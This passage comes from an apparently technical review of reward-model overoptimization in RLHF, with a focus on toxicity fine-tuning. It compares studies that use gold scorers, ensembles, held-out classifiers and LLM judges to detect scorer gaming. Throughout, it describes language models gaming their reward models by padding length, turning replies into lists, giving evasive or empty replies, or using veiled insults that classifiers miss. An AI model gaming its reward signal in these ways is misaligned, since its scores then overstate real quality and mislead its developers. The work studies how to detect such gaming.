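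Gao and colleagues found no formula that fits the training score well. The score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell that the peak has passed.

### Scorer size, labels and the KL penalty

With larger training scorers, the decline started later and was milder. Gao and colleagues trained scorers of different sizes on 90,000 comparisons and found that both constants in the best-of-n curve, a and b, changed smoothly with the scorer's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a stayed the same at every size and b fell as the scorer grew.

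More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, scorers of every size did little better than chance, and larger scorers did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to improve. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely changed the scorer's loss on held-out comparisons (0.684 compared with 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693), while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the earlier work found no explicit law for the number of labels, so a developer can't calculate from that earlier work how many labelled comments a toxicity classifier needs before training against it is safe.

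The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between training score and gold score was also nearly the same.

Toxicity fine-tuning relies on the KL penalty, but in these runs the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty made the model stop sooner on the same curve, much as ending the run early would. It also raised the training score at any given distance without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

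KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against training score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

### Splitting the labels in half

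A developer without a gold scorer can build a held-out scorer from the labels already collected, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their data came from crowdworkers who talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks, and others tried to provoke harmful replies, including toxic language.

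The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half, one set for training language models and the other held out for evaluation. Both sets covered the same seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, as did the language models. In one group of runs, every language model trained against the 52-billion-parameter training reward model. In the other, each trained against the training reward model of its own size. All seven held-out reward models then rated every language model.

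The training scorer and the held-out scorer gave the models similar average scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training scorer's average was higher, and the gap kept widening. Larger training scorers were more reliable, while small ones eventually produced models that scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter held-out scorer.

This check needs no new labels, though each scorer trains on only half of the existing ones, which makes it attractive for toxicity work. However, both halves come from the same crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions, so any bias in the labels affects both scorers. Bai and colleagues say the test is not conclusive, because the two scorers may fail in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both scorers began from language models trained on the same text, so the test probably understates how much the model games its scorer.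 The split exposes only the private error that comes from training on one half of the comparisons rather than the other. Agreement during the first 150,000 samples shows that the model had not yet exploited that error.

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of their final model from different points in training. The reward model predicted considerably larger gains than people's choices showed. Much of the difference arose because the crowdworkers' conversations were unlike the prompts used to measure the score. The models wrote every reply in the crowdworkers' conversations, but only one reply to an existing conversation in the automatic measurement. When the reward model rated the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions were closer to people's choices but still too high.

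One of their failures is directly relevant to toxicity. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to any slightly sensitive message, such as advice to seek therapy. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the labelled data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Crowdworkers in the provocation task had picked the more harmful reply each time, so the labels taught the scorer what a bad reply looks like but very little about how a good reply differs from an empty one. A held-out scorer trained on the other half of those labels would have the same weakness, and so would a second toxicity classifier, because its labels also mark what is offensive. The researchers partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in training.

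### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

The largest claims for ensembles come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, who combined five scorers in three ways. Besides the mean and the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation, they tried uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts from the mean a multiple λ of the variance among the five scores:

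combined score = mean − λ · variance

Three invented outputs show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | Scores from the five members | Mean | Minimum | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult that one member catches | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Plain, decent sentence | 0.68 from all five | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Insult that every member misses | 0.9 from all five | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

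The mean ranks the first insult above the decent sentence, while the two cautious rules rank it below. No rule helps with the second insult.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-scorer design with openly available models. The gold scorer had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the training scorers had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each training scorer learned from the same 46,000 prompts, each with a pair of responses, and chose the better response in 60 to 75 per cent of held-out pairs. The five members of an ensemble differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random, because human labellers disagree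 at about that rate.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, all three rules ended with a gold score about 30 per cent higher than the average single scorer's, or about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. The gold score did not fall under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy.

The decline was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not remove it. With a penalty weight of 0.01, they prevented it. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2 for the same protection, which made the final model much worse. The choice of rule also mattered more with PPO. With 7-million-parameter scorers and noisy labels, PPO on the mean beat PPO on a single scorer on only 50.8 per cent of prompts, while PPO with the uncertainty-weighted rule beat the single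 scorer on 59.0 per cent. With 1.3-billion-parameter scorers, the figures were 56.2 and 63.1 per cent.

The spread among the members' scores suggests why. During PPO on the mean, it almost tripled with clean labels and grew about two and a half times with noisy labels. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, it grew by only about 20 per cent with noisy labels. Training on the mean can evidently find outputs that one or two members overrate badly enough to lift the average. Four or five members were enough, and extending PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps did not bring the decline back.

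Coste and colleagues found that slight differences in their individual scorers' accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict which scorers would be gamed. The scorer with the worst held-out loss avoided the decline, while others with better losses did not. This matters to anyone choosing a single toxicity classifier to train against.

Their conclusion that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the decline is partly due to the type of noise they added. Random label flips raised disagreement among the members from the start, which means the flips caused errors that differed between members, the kind that ensembles remove. Real labelling mistakes are often systematic. If many labellers read African-American English as rude, every scorer trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and the members will agree. An experiment with random flips can't show how an ensemble handles such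 shared errors.

### Members that share their pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be, using human labels for two of their three tasks. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a large body of text (pretraining) and then learns from labelled examples (fine-tuning). They pretrained the T5 model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), each time with a different random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

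The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant in a dialogue (on data from Bai and colleagues), and summarising news articles without stating anything the article did not support. The scorers for the first two tasks were trained on people's preferences, while those for the third were classifiers that predicted whether one text follows from another.

On ordinary held-out data, the 25 scorers looked interchangeable. On the Reddit task, the 3-billion-parameter scorers averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The scorers differed when each picked the best of many outputs and the others rated its choice. The average scores for the 3-billion-parameter scorers were as follows.

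| Who rates the output | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer that picked it | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| Scorers with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Scorers with different pretraining | 2.35 | 1.96 |
| Any scorer, for a random output | 0.67 | 0.59 |

This table shows how much of the overstatement a held-out scorer can detect. On the Reddit summaries, scorers whose pretraining differed from the picker's measured an overstatement of 0.53 points, while scorers that shared its pretraining measured only 0.25, a little under half as much. That fraction was about three-fifths on the dialogue task and only about a quarter for the smallest scorers on the Reddit task. All 25 scorers were trained on the same labels, so even the 0.53 figure excludes any overstatement caused by errors in those labels.

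Two toxicity classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy of BERT correspond to the second row. A held-out classifier built on a different base model should be a noticeably stronger check, even if both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's comments.

Ensembles of five scorers also did better when the scorers had different pretraining. The researchers used a still larger T5 reward model, pretrained separately, to judge how often each method's chosen output beat an output of the starting model. When 3-billion-parameter scorers chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries and the ensembles used the mean score, the win rate was 85.3 per cent for a single scorer, 87.3 per cent for five scorers with shared pretraining and 90.0 per cent for five with different pretraining. On the dialogue task, with 32 replies to choose from, the figures were 77.9, 80.5 and 81.6 per cent.

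Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly and exposed the limits of both kinds of ensemble. The table gives the larger judge's average score on the dialogue task after PPO against 220-million-parameter scorers, again with the mean rule. A smaller KL penalty lets the model move further from its starting point.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single scorer | Five with shared pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
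|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Loosening the penalty eventually hurts results in every column. An ensemble of differently pretrained scorers reaches a higher peak and starts to fall later. With 3-billion-parameter scorers, the single scorer's result still fell from 2.32 to 2.25 when the penalty went from 0.025 to 0.01, while both kinds of ensemble kept improving.

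The rule for combining scores made little difference at any model size. At 3 billion parameters, the mean was best or nearly best, and the minimum was slightly worse. At 220 million, the cautious rules did slightly better on the Reddit task. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found a large advantage for cautious rules under PPO. Their random label noise may explain the difference, since it gives individual ensemble members more large errors, which cautious rules limit.

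Preference training lets each ensemble member add an arbitrary offset to its scores for a given prompt, which makes the minimum or median across members meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps the sum of each pair of scores near zero. Classifiers trained on individual labels, such as toxicity classifiers, don't need this correction. They can still use the range from 0 to 1 differently, as Hartmann and colleagues' objection to Perspective's normalisation implies, so a minimum over Perspective and toxic-bert may mostly reflect whichever tends to score more harshly.

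The T5 judge in these comparisons was trained on the same preference labels as the scorers it was checking. The researchers therefore ran a second check in which PaLM 2 Large, a general Google model not trained on those labels, chose the better of two responses, eight times in each order. Ensembles again beat single scorers, but the win rate fell in reinforcement learning runs where the T5 judge had shown less of a decline. A held-out scorer trained on the same labels as the training scorer can therefore give good scores to a model that is getting worse by an outside judge's ratings.

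### Gaming that every member missed

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that no ensemble had prevented. Using simple counts, they compared outputs during training with the responses people had preferred and rejected in the labelled data, and found five such changes.

- On the dialogue task, about half of the replies turned into lists. In the labelled data about 8 per cent of replies were lists, and people had preferred and rejected them equally often.
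- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- The longest stretch that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual support became much shorter.
- The same news summaries lost most of their numbers and so became less specific.

Every member of the ensembles rewarded these changes, so combining their scores could not stop them. According to the researchers, ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but badly for text far from anything in the labelled data, where all the members extend the same rough pattern in the same direction. For example, a small preference for longer summaries in the data becomes a reward that keeps growing with length. In a related result, the study of direct alignment methods found that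 smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length did not stop the decline.

The news task is the most similar of the three to toxicity fine-tuning, because its scorer is a classifier that checks for one kind of fault. In both cases a model can avoid the fault by saying less, for example by leaving numbers out of a summary or giving a reply with no content. Ensembles helped least on the news task, and it made little difference whether their members shared pretraining. The researchers suspect that when scorers check for a single property, they all accept the same easy way of satisfying it. If so, toxicity ensembles should perform closer to the news result than to the more encouraging dialogue results.

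The method they used to find these changes takes very little work once someone has thought of a statistic to track. A developer could measure reply length, the share of replies that decline to answer, and the share that mention gay people or use African-American English, then compare each with the same figure for the starting model. Large changes that the labels were not meant to encourage would point to the outputs that people should read.

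### Later attempts to make one scorer cautious

Using five separately pretrained scorers takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ways to get a cautious reward with less. Some of it averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models, so training runs only one scorer. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this work, like the work on ensembles built from small add-on modules, uses only models that share their pretraining. It therefore reduces the compute needed for the weaker kind of ensemble but lacks the variety in pretraining that helped most in the group's experiments.

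Another approach keeps the language model away from text that the scorer can't score reliably. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one network both to score responses and to predict which tokens could come next in text like the scorer's training data. A response counts as unsupported if it contains a token that this prediction rules out. During PPO, the critic's estimate for such a token drops to the lowest possible value, so the model learns to avoid it. Other tokens keep their usual estimates, whereas a KL penalty or a cautious ensemble also discourages outputs that the scorer can score reliably.

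Their test of the idea gives the most useful result for checking a finished model. They collected responses from throughout a training run, paired each with a response from the starting model, and measured how often the training scorer and the gold scorer agreed on which was better. The scorers agreed on 75.91 per cent of pairs for supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10 per cent for unsupported ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

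This measurement directly confirms that scorers fail most on unfamiliar text, and it gives developers a flag that requires no second scorer. The flag would probably miss the backhanded compliment, though. "As long as you explain everything twice" consists of common words in a common order, so nothing in it would count as unsupported, and the classifier fails to recognise the insult even though the text is familiar. Even for supported responses, the scorer differed from the gold scorer on about one pair in four.

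*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model instead. The method starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly samples several responses from a base model, picks the one with the highest score, and adjusts the reward model to shrink the difference between that score and the score of a reference response. At the same time, it penalises the reward model for any loss of accuracy on the human preference data. The resulting reward model gives high scores only where they are needed to fit those data.

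On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with the adjusted scorer beat human-written summaries 39.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent for the original scorer. PPO against the adjusted scorer also produced good summaries without a KL penalty, even though the model moved far from its starting point. The theoretical guarantee covers only language models whose outputs the labelled data represent adequately. The method also lowers the scores of winning responses without anyone checking them first, so it treats real improvements and responses that exploit the scorer alike unless the labels distinguish them. For toxicity, it might lower the scores of the friendliest replies along with those of veiled insults.

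Neither 2025 method overturns the conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce gaming without ending it. Dai and colleagues repeat the objection that all members of an ensemble may overrate the same unfamiliar responses. Their method and the pessimistic scorer are alternatives to ensembles for training a model, and either might well produce a better one. They are less useful as checks, because a scorer adjusted before or during training is still the training scorer, and a good score from it still needs outside confirmation.

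### What the stand-in leaves out

The gold scorer is a language model with a scoring layer, and it makes mistakes. In the riddle about the thing full of holes, it rated the pothole answer above "A sponge". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold scorer and the training scorers all came from the GPT-3 family, so exploiting an error they share looks like a real gain. The researchers' main stated limitation is a related gap, which is that their design covers the difference between the scorer and the labels but not the difference between the labels and what people want. Both gaps hide gaming, so the measured declines are more likely to be too small than too large. With PaLM 2, a judge further removed from the training labels found more gaming, which supports this.

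The language models were also small or old by current standards. The largest had 52 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 2 billion. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and cautioned that the fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

Almost all the tasks concern helpfulness or summaries, where a response can nearly always be better and the reward model's score has no upper limit. A toxicity classifier's score can't exceed 1, and most outputs of a reasonable model are already close to that, so the training score can't climb steadily with d as it does in these experiments. Gaming would have to show up in the few outputs that still score badly, and we don't know whether the gold score of a model trained on a toxicity classifier would rise and fall in the same way. Only the data from Bai and colleagues include attempts to provoke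 toxic language, and their split-data curves don't report those conversations separately.

The curves also average over prompts, while toxicity fine-tuning is meant to fix the tail, the few worst outputs. If the 980 better outputs out of 1,000 rise from 0.90 to 0.92 and the 20 worst fall from 0.30 to 0.10, the average gold score rises from 0.888 to 0.904, although CVaR at α = 0.02 falls by two-thirds. The average can also fall because the model has started to write dull or evasive replies, even though the abusive ones are gone.

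Adapting the design to toxicity would take few changes. The gold scorer could be a large model fine-tuned on carefully labelled abuse, including veiled insults and harmless uses of slurs, and the training scorer could be a small classifier trained on the large model's labels. Researchers could then run ordinary RLHF and the risk-averse method of Chaudhary and colleagues side by side and plot three quantities against the KL divergence: the average gold score, the gold scorer's CVaR over the outputs it scores worst, and the share of the training scorer's tail that the gold scorer rates harmless. The third would show how much of the training pressure goes to false alarms as real abuse becomes rare.

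## Toxicity fine-tuning studies scored by a second classifier

Unlike the gold-scorer experiments, the detoxification studies trained models to be less toxic, using the classifiers that researchers in the field rely on. Their results can show different things depending on which scorer was used to train the model, which was used to measure it, and what the two have in common.

| Study or model | Training scorer | Test scorer | What the two share |
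|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse RLHF, from Chaudhary and colleagues | toxic-bert | toxic-bert | Everything |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, main test | toxic-bert | toxic-bert | Everything |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning, second test | toxic-bert | Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, as LLM judge | Probably no toxicity labels |
| Fine-grained RLHF, from Wu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | Everything, unless Jigsaw updated the service in between |
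| Training with verbal labels, from Abadal Lloret and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | The same |
| Quark, as Chaudhary and colleagues rated it | Perspective | toxic-bert | Jigsaw's idea of toxicity |

In four of the six rows, the training scorer also measured the result, so those scores can't reveal scorer gaming.

### Risk-averse RLHF: toxic-bert in both roles

Chaudhary and colleagues built two toxicity tasks. In the first, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 gets up to 8 tokens of a Wikipedia comment from a Jigsaw competition and writes up to 32 more. In the second, it gets up to 32 tokens from RealToxicityPrompts and writes 32 more. Toxic prompts make up 30 per cent of the training prompts and half of the test prompts. The paper names toxic-bert as the reward model for the Jigsaw task. For the other task, one results table labels the toxic-bert score "reward".

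The main table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, where higher means less toxic. The spreads are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Model | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| GPT-2, with an instruction to write non-toxic text | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| DExperts, which steers word choice during generation | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| Supervised training on non-toxic examples | 0.53 | 1.15 |
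| Quark | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.69 (± 0.03) | 2.56 (± 0.08) |
| Risk-averse RLHF | 2.06 (± 0.06) | 2.83 (± 0.05) |

The scores fall well outside the range from 0 to 1, so they appear to be toxic-bert's raw outputs with the sign reversed. If so, a score of 2.83 corresponds to a toxicity probability of about 6 per cent, 2.56 to 7 per cent, and 1.66 to 16 per cent. On this scale, reducing an output's toxicity probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises its score by 2.3 points, as much as reducing it from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A model can therefore raise its average score by making harmless text look even more harmless, even if its insults remain as toxic as before.

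The hardest prompts are those that toxic-bert itself scored at +5 or below, which means a toxicity probability of about 0.7 per cent or more. This "tail" therefore includes every prompt not rated almost certainly clean, and is probably at least half of the test set, since half of the test prompts are toxic. The +5 may be a misprint, because the film-review task in the same paper uses a cut-off of −2.5. With either cut-off, the figure is not the CVaR of the model's outputs, because the tail is defined by the prompts' scores. The advantage of fixing the prompts is that every model is tested on the same ones, and errors in scoring a model's outputs do not affect which outputs are in its tail.

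The printed samples suggest that the classifier scores the prompt together with the continuation. One prompt calls a Wikipedia article "crap" and scores −2.57. The ordinary RLHF model's continuation calls the article rubbish, and the score is −2.49. The risk-averse model's continuation is a dull sentence about podcasts and article titles, and the score is 1.36, a toxicity probability of about 20 per cent. That is high for a remark about podcasts unless the classifier's input also included the word "crap". If so, a model can improve its score by adding enough bland text to an ugly prompt, without answering it decently.

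The perplexity figures can't rule this out either, because Chaudhary and colleagues computed them on a fixed set of non-toxic test passages, not on the models' own outputs. The figures measure how probable those passages are under each model, which shows how far the model has drifted from ordinary English but not whether its own continuations make sense. On RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity was 174 for untreated GPT-2, 123 after supervised training, 147 after ordinary RLHF and 155 after risk-averse RLHF.

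Risk-averse RLHF beat ordinary RLHF by 0.27 points on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.36 on the Jigsaw comments, several times the spread between runs. In a single run, its average over all the RealToxicityPrompts test prompts was also higher (4.58 compared with 4.29). These results are good evidence that the method is better at raising toxic-bert's score on difficult prompts, but not that it makes a model less toxic, because both models were trained against toxic-bert and the more effective optimiser would also be better at finding its errors.

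### Models that never trained against toxic-bert

The same table contains an accidental held-out test. Chaudhary and colleagues downloaded Quark, which was trained on Perspective scores, and rated it with toxic-bert. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 2.59, about the same as the 2.56 of the ordinary RLHF model, which was trained directly against toxic-bert. On the Jigsaw comments it scored somewhat lower than the RLHF model, 1.52 compared with 1.69.

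Quark's good toxic-bert score shows that its improvement did not come mainly from errors specific to Perspective. Either the model really improved, or Perspective and toxic-bert share the same errors. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Quark uses GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) and the table has no untreated GPT-2 Large for comparison.

Two other rows may reflect disagreement between the classifiers. For the supervised stage on RealToxicityPrompts, the researchers trained GPT-2 only on text that Perspective scored below 0.5, which they counted as non-toxic. The model's toxic-bert score then got worse, falling from 1.66 to 1.15 on hard prompts and, in the separate single-run table, from 3.58 to 3.15 on average over all prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues say that supervised training improved on the base model in both of their main results tables, which is true of the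 Jigsaw comments (0.35 to 0.53) but not of the RealToxicityPrompts scores. Another possible cause of the drop is that supervised training taught the model to stay closer to the tone of its prompt, which would worsen its scores on toxic prompts whichever classifier did the rating.

DExperts combines GPT-2 with one language model trained on non-toxic text and another trained on toxic text, and favours words that are likely under the non-toxic model but not under the toxic one. In the Perspective test by Wu and colleagues, it lowered maximum toxicity by 29 per cent, from 0.192 to 0.136. In the toxic-bert test by Chaudhary and colleagues, it scored slightly worse than untreated GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts and slightly better on the Jigsaw comments. Chaudhary and colleagues also used plain GPT-2 in place of the non-toxic model, averaged single continuations and looked only at hard prompts, while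 the Perspective test took the worst of four continuations for each prompt. Because of these differences, the gap between the results doesn't measure how far the classifiers disagree, but it is a reason to run both on the same outputs.

### Risk-conditioned fine-tuning: CVaR and an LLM judge

Liu and colleagues measure the tail more directly. For each test prompt they sample 64 continuations, score each with toxic-bert's toxicity probability, and average the most toxic fraction α, which is 13 of the 64 at α = 0.2. They train on α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and test at the unseen values in between.

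They then added Gemma 4 31B as a judge, which they say was partly to make the evaluation less dependent on the training signal. The judge gives a safety score from 0 to 10, using a prompt from earlier work on safe RLHF. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average toxicity score from toxic-bert over the worst outputs (lower is better). The second is how often the judge preferred that model to the risk-conditioned one. All models start from Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters.

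| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.460 / 0.0% | 0.440 / 0.1% | 0.420 / 0.0% | 0.400 / 2.4% |
| Untreated, with α explained in the prompt | 0.390 / 0.2% | 0.360 / 0.8% | 0.320 / 4.1% | 0.280 / 8.8% |
| Blend of two risk-averse models | 0.138 / 28.2% | 0.114 / 37.4% | 0.101 / 41.8% | 0.093 / 41.6% |
| Best of five risk-averse models | 0.105 / 50.1% | 0.097 / 49.2% | 0.091 / 49.2% | 0.082 / 50.8% |
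| Risk-averse model trained for that α | 0.104 / 49.3% | 0.094 / 51.4% | 0.091 / 50.8% | 0.079 / 53.5% |
| Risk-conditioned model | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

The judge and toxic-bert rank the models in almost the same order at every α. Their rankings differ only in the last three rows, where toxic-bert's figures are within 0.004 of each other and the standard deviation over five training runs is about 0.04.

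Only the first two rows help show whether the models gamed the scorer. The models in the other four rows all trained against toxic-bert, so comparing them shows which one optimised its score best but reveals little about errors they all learned to exploit. Gemma almost never preferred the untreated model, which had not trained against toxic-bert. This is the best held-out evidence in this group of studies, and it makes it unlikely that the whole improvement consists of errors peculiar to toxic-bert.

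A win rate does not show how much of the improvement is real, because it records which model scored higher but not by how much. If Gemma, the held-out judge, rated the untreated model 5.0 and the trained one 5.1 on every prompt, the trained model would win every time, just as it would with ratings of 2 and 9. Liu and colleagues report Gemma's win rates but not its average scores, so readers can't compare the size of the gain under Gemma with the fall in toxic-bert's figure from 0.460 to 0.105.

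The description of the judge, Gemma, also doesn't specify whether it rated the worst 13 of 64 outputs, all 64, or one per prompt. The win rates are consistent with more than one of these. The untreated model has no α setting, yet its win rate rises from 0.0 per cent at α = 0.2 to 2.4 per cent at α = 0.8. This could be because the judge averaged over a larger share of its outputs, or because the risk-conditioned model is less cautious at the higher setting. If Gemma rated all the outputs, the win rates describe average behaviour and there is no held-out evidence for the tail result. If it rated the outputs that toxic-bert ranked worst, its ratings exclude the insults that toxic-bert missed. The tail would include those insults only if Gemma's own ranking determined it.

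By toxic-bert's scores, training on the far tail made the worst outputs less toxic and the next-worst slightly more toxic. Liu and colleagues also trained risk-averse models at single values of α, using the original code, and tested each at all four levels. Average toxicity over the worst 13 outputs was 0.292 for the model trained at α = 0.9 and 0.105 for the one trained at α = 0.1. Over the worst 52 outputs, the averages were close, at 0.094 and 0.086, so the other 39 outputs in that group averaged 0.028 for the first model and 0.080 for the second.

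Two patterns in the numbers are reasons for caution. First, the same calculation for the untreated model gives its middling outputs an average toxicity of 0.38, barely below the 0.46 of its worst ones, so this model has almost no distinct tail of highly toxic outputs. Second, the researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-2.8B, which is 40 times larger. For the untreated model, the prompted model and the five risk-averse models trained at single values of α, all 28 toxicity figures are exactly 0.005 lower than those for the small model. Separately trained models would not normally differ by a constant, so the larger-model table adds little independent support until the researchers explain this.

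They caution that reward models are imperfect proxies for human judgement and that training against a proxy may bring "reward hacking or superficial improvements". They say human evaluation would be valuable additional validation, and propose asking people to score a set of responses for each prompt and averaging the worst scores. With 64 responses per prompt, 100 prompts would require 6,400 ratings for each model.

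### Perspective in both roles, and Perspective over time

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large against Perspective in two ways. The ordinary version scores the whole continuation once, at the end. The fine-grained version calls Perspective after each sentence and rewards the change in the score:

reward for sentence j = Perspective(sentences 1 to j − 1) − Perspective(sentences 1 to j)

Suppose a continuation has a toxicity score of 0.10 after its first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third, and that empty text scores 0. The three fine-grained rewards are −0.10, −0.50 and +0.05, which add up to −0.55. The ordinary reward is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The two totals differ by 1 for any text, so without discounting, both versions favour the same continuations. The fine-grained version only adds information about which sentences raised or lowered the score.

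Averaged over three runs, maximum toxicity over four continuations fell from 0.192 for untreated GPT-2 to 0.130 with the ordinary reward and 0.081 with the fine-grained one. Perplexity, measured on the model's own outputs by the larger GPT-2 XL, was 9.58, 11.75 and 9.77 respectively, so the fine-grained model had not lowered its toxicity score by writing gibberish. But a reward that identifies the sentence responsible for a bad score helps a model learn which wordings escape Perspective just as much as it helps it learn which insults to drop.

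The paper names the test scorer as the "PERPLEXITY API", apparently a misprint for Perspective. If so, the toxicity experiment has no held-out scorer, and the paper's human evaluation covers only its other task, question answering. The comparison with DExperts (0.136) and GeDi (0.154), which both steer word choice, also favours the fine-tuned models, because neither method optimises Perspective's score.

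Perspective's unannounced updates are a second problem. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues re-scored the Quark model, its expected maximum toxicity was 24 per cent lower, although the model had not changed. The fine-grained reward's advantage over the ordinary one is 38 per cent, so an update can produce a difference more than half as large as the one credited to a new method. Scoring every model on the same day keeps these updates from distorting the ranking.

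If the classifier is updated between training and testing, the model is tested with a slightly different scorer from the one it was trained against. The update may have fixed some errors that the model had learned to exploit, which would shrink the measured gain. This is in principle a weak held-out test, but researchers can't use it because they can't tell a fixed error from a general shift in the scores.

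### How independent the second scorer is

A second classifier may make the same errors as the first. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained their own reward model because existing classifiers often wrongly flag text as toxic when it mentions frequent targets of abuse, such as Muslim, Jewish, Black or Asian people. They cite earlier studies in which stronger detoxification made this bias worse.

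The reward model learns several related tasks at once, which is meant to stop it from treating the name of a group as a sign of abuse. But it learned from about 1.8 million comments in another Jigsaw collection, so it may share labelling errors with toxic-bert and Perspective.

Faal and colleagues also deal with a weakness of ranking outputs across prompts. They use no critic. For each sampled continuation, they subtract the reward of the continuation the model would write if it always chose its most probable next word:

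advantage = R(sampled continuation) − R(most probable continuation)

Both continuations follow the same prompt, so any penalty the classifier attaches to the prompt itself appears in both terms and cancels, but its errors about particular continuations remain. The prompt penalty doesn't cancel when risk-averse RLHF ranks a batch of different prompts.

A good model can also fail its held-out test because it was trained against a more careful scorer. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 outputs mention gay people harmlessly, and the held-out classifier flags 30 per cent of such outputs. A model trained against an unbiased scorer keeps all 50 mentions and gets 15 false alarms. A model trained against a biased scorer cuts the mentions to 5 and gets one or two false alarms. The held-out classifier would rate the second model less toxic only because it mentions gay people less often. When two scorers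 disagree, someone has to read the outputs they disagree about before concluding that the model exploited its training scorer.

An LLM judge differs more from the training scorer than a second Jigsaw classifier does. Gemma's pretraining differs from toxic-bert's, and it follows a written instruction instead of learning from comment labels. With 31 billion parameters, it should also recognise more veiled insults than a small classifier. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that different pretraining alone exposes considerably more of the training scorer's errors.

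But Liu and colleagues asked the judge only about safety, and an empty or confused reply can be safe. Their samples from a related task show the problem, although those scores come from the training scorer, a harmfulness model, and not from Gemma. A user asks how to make the mailman hand over a neighbour's packages. One reply refuses, then explains that the mailman is a vendor who must pay in full for the goods he has received. It got a reward of 3.23. Another refuses, then suggests contacting the postal service and asking the mailman politely. It got 1.37. The first reply may be safer, but its score doesn't show that it is nonsense. A judge's safety score is likely to have the same gap, and neither the CVaR figures nor the win rates come with a measure of fluency or relevance that would reveal it.

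### What agreement between scorers shows

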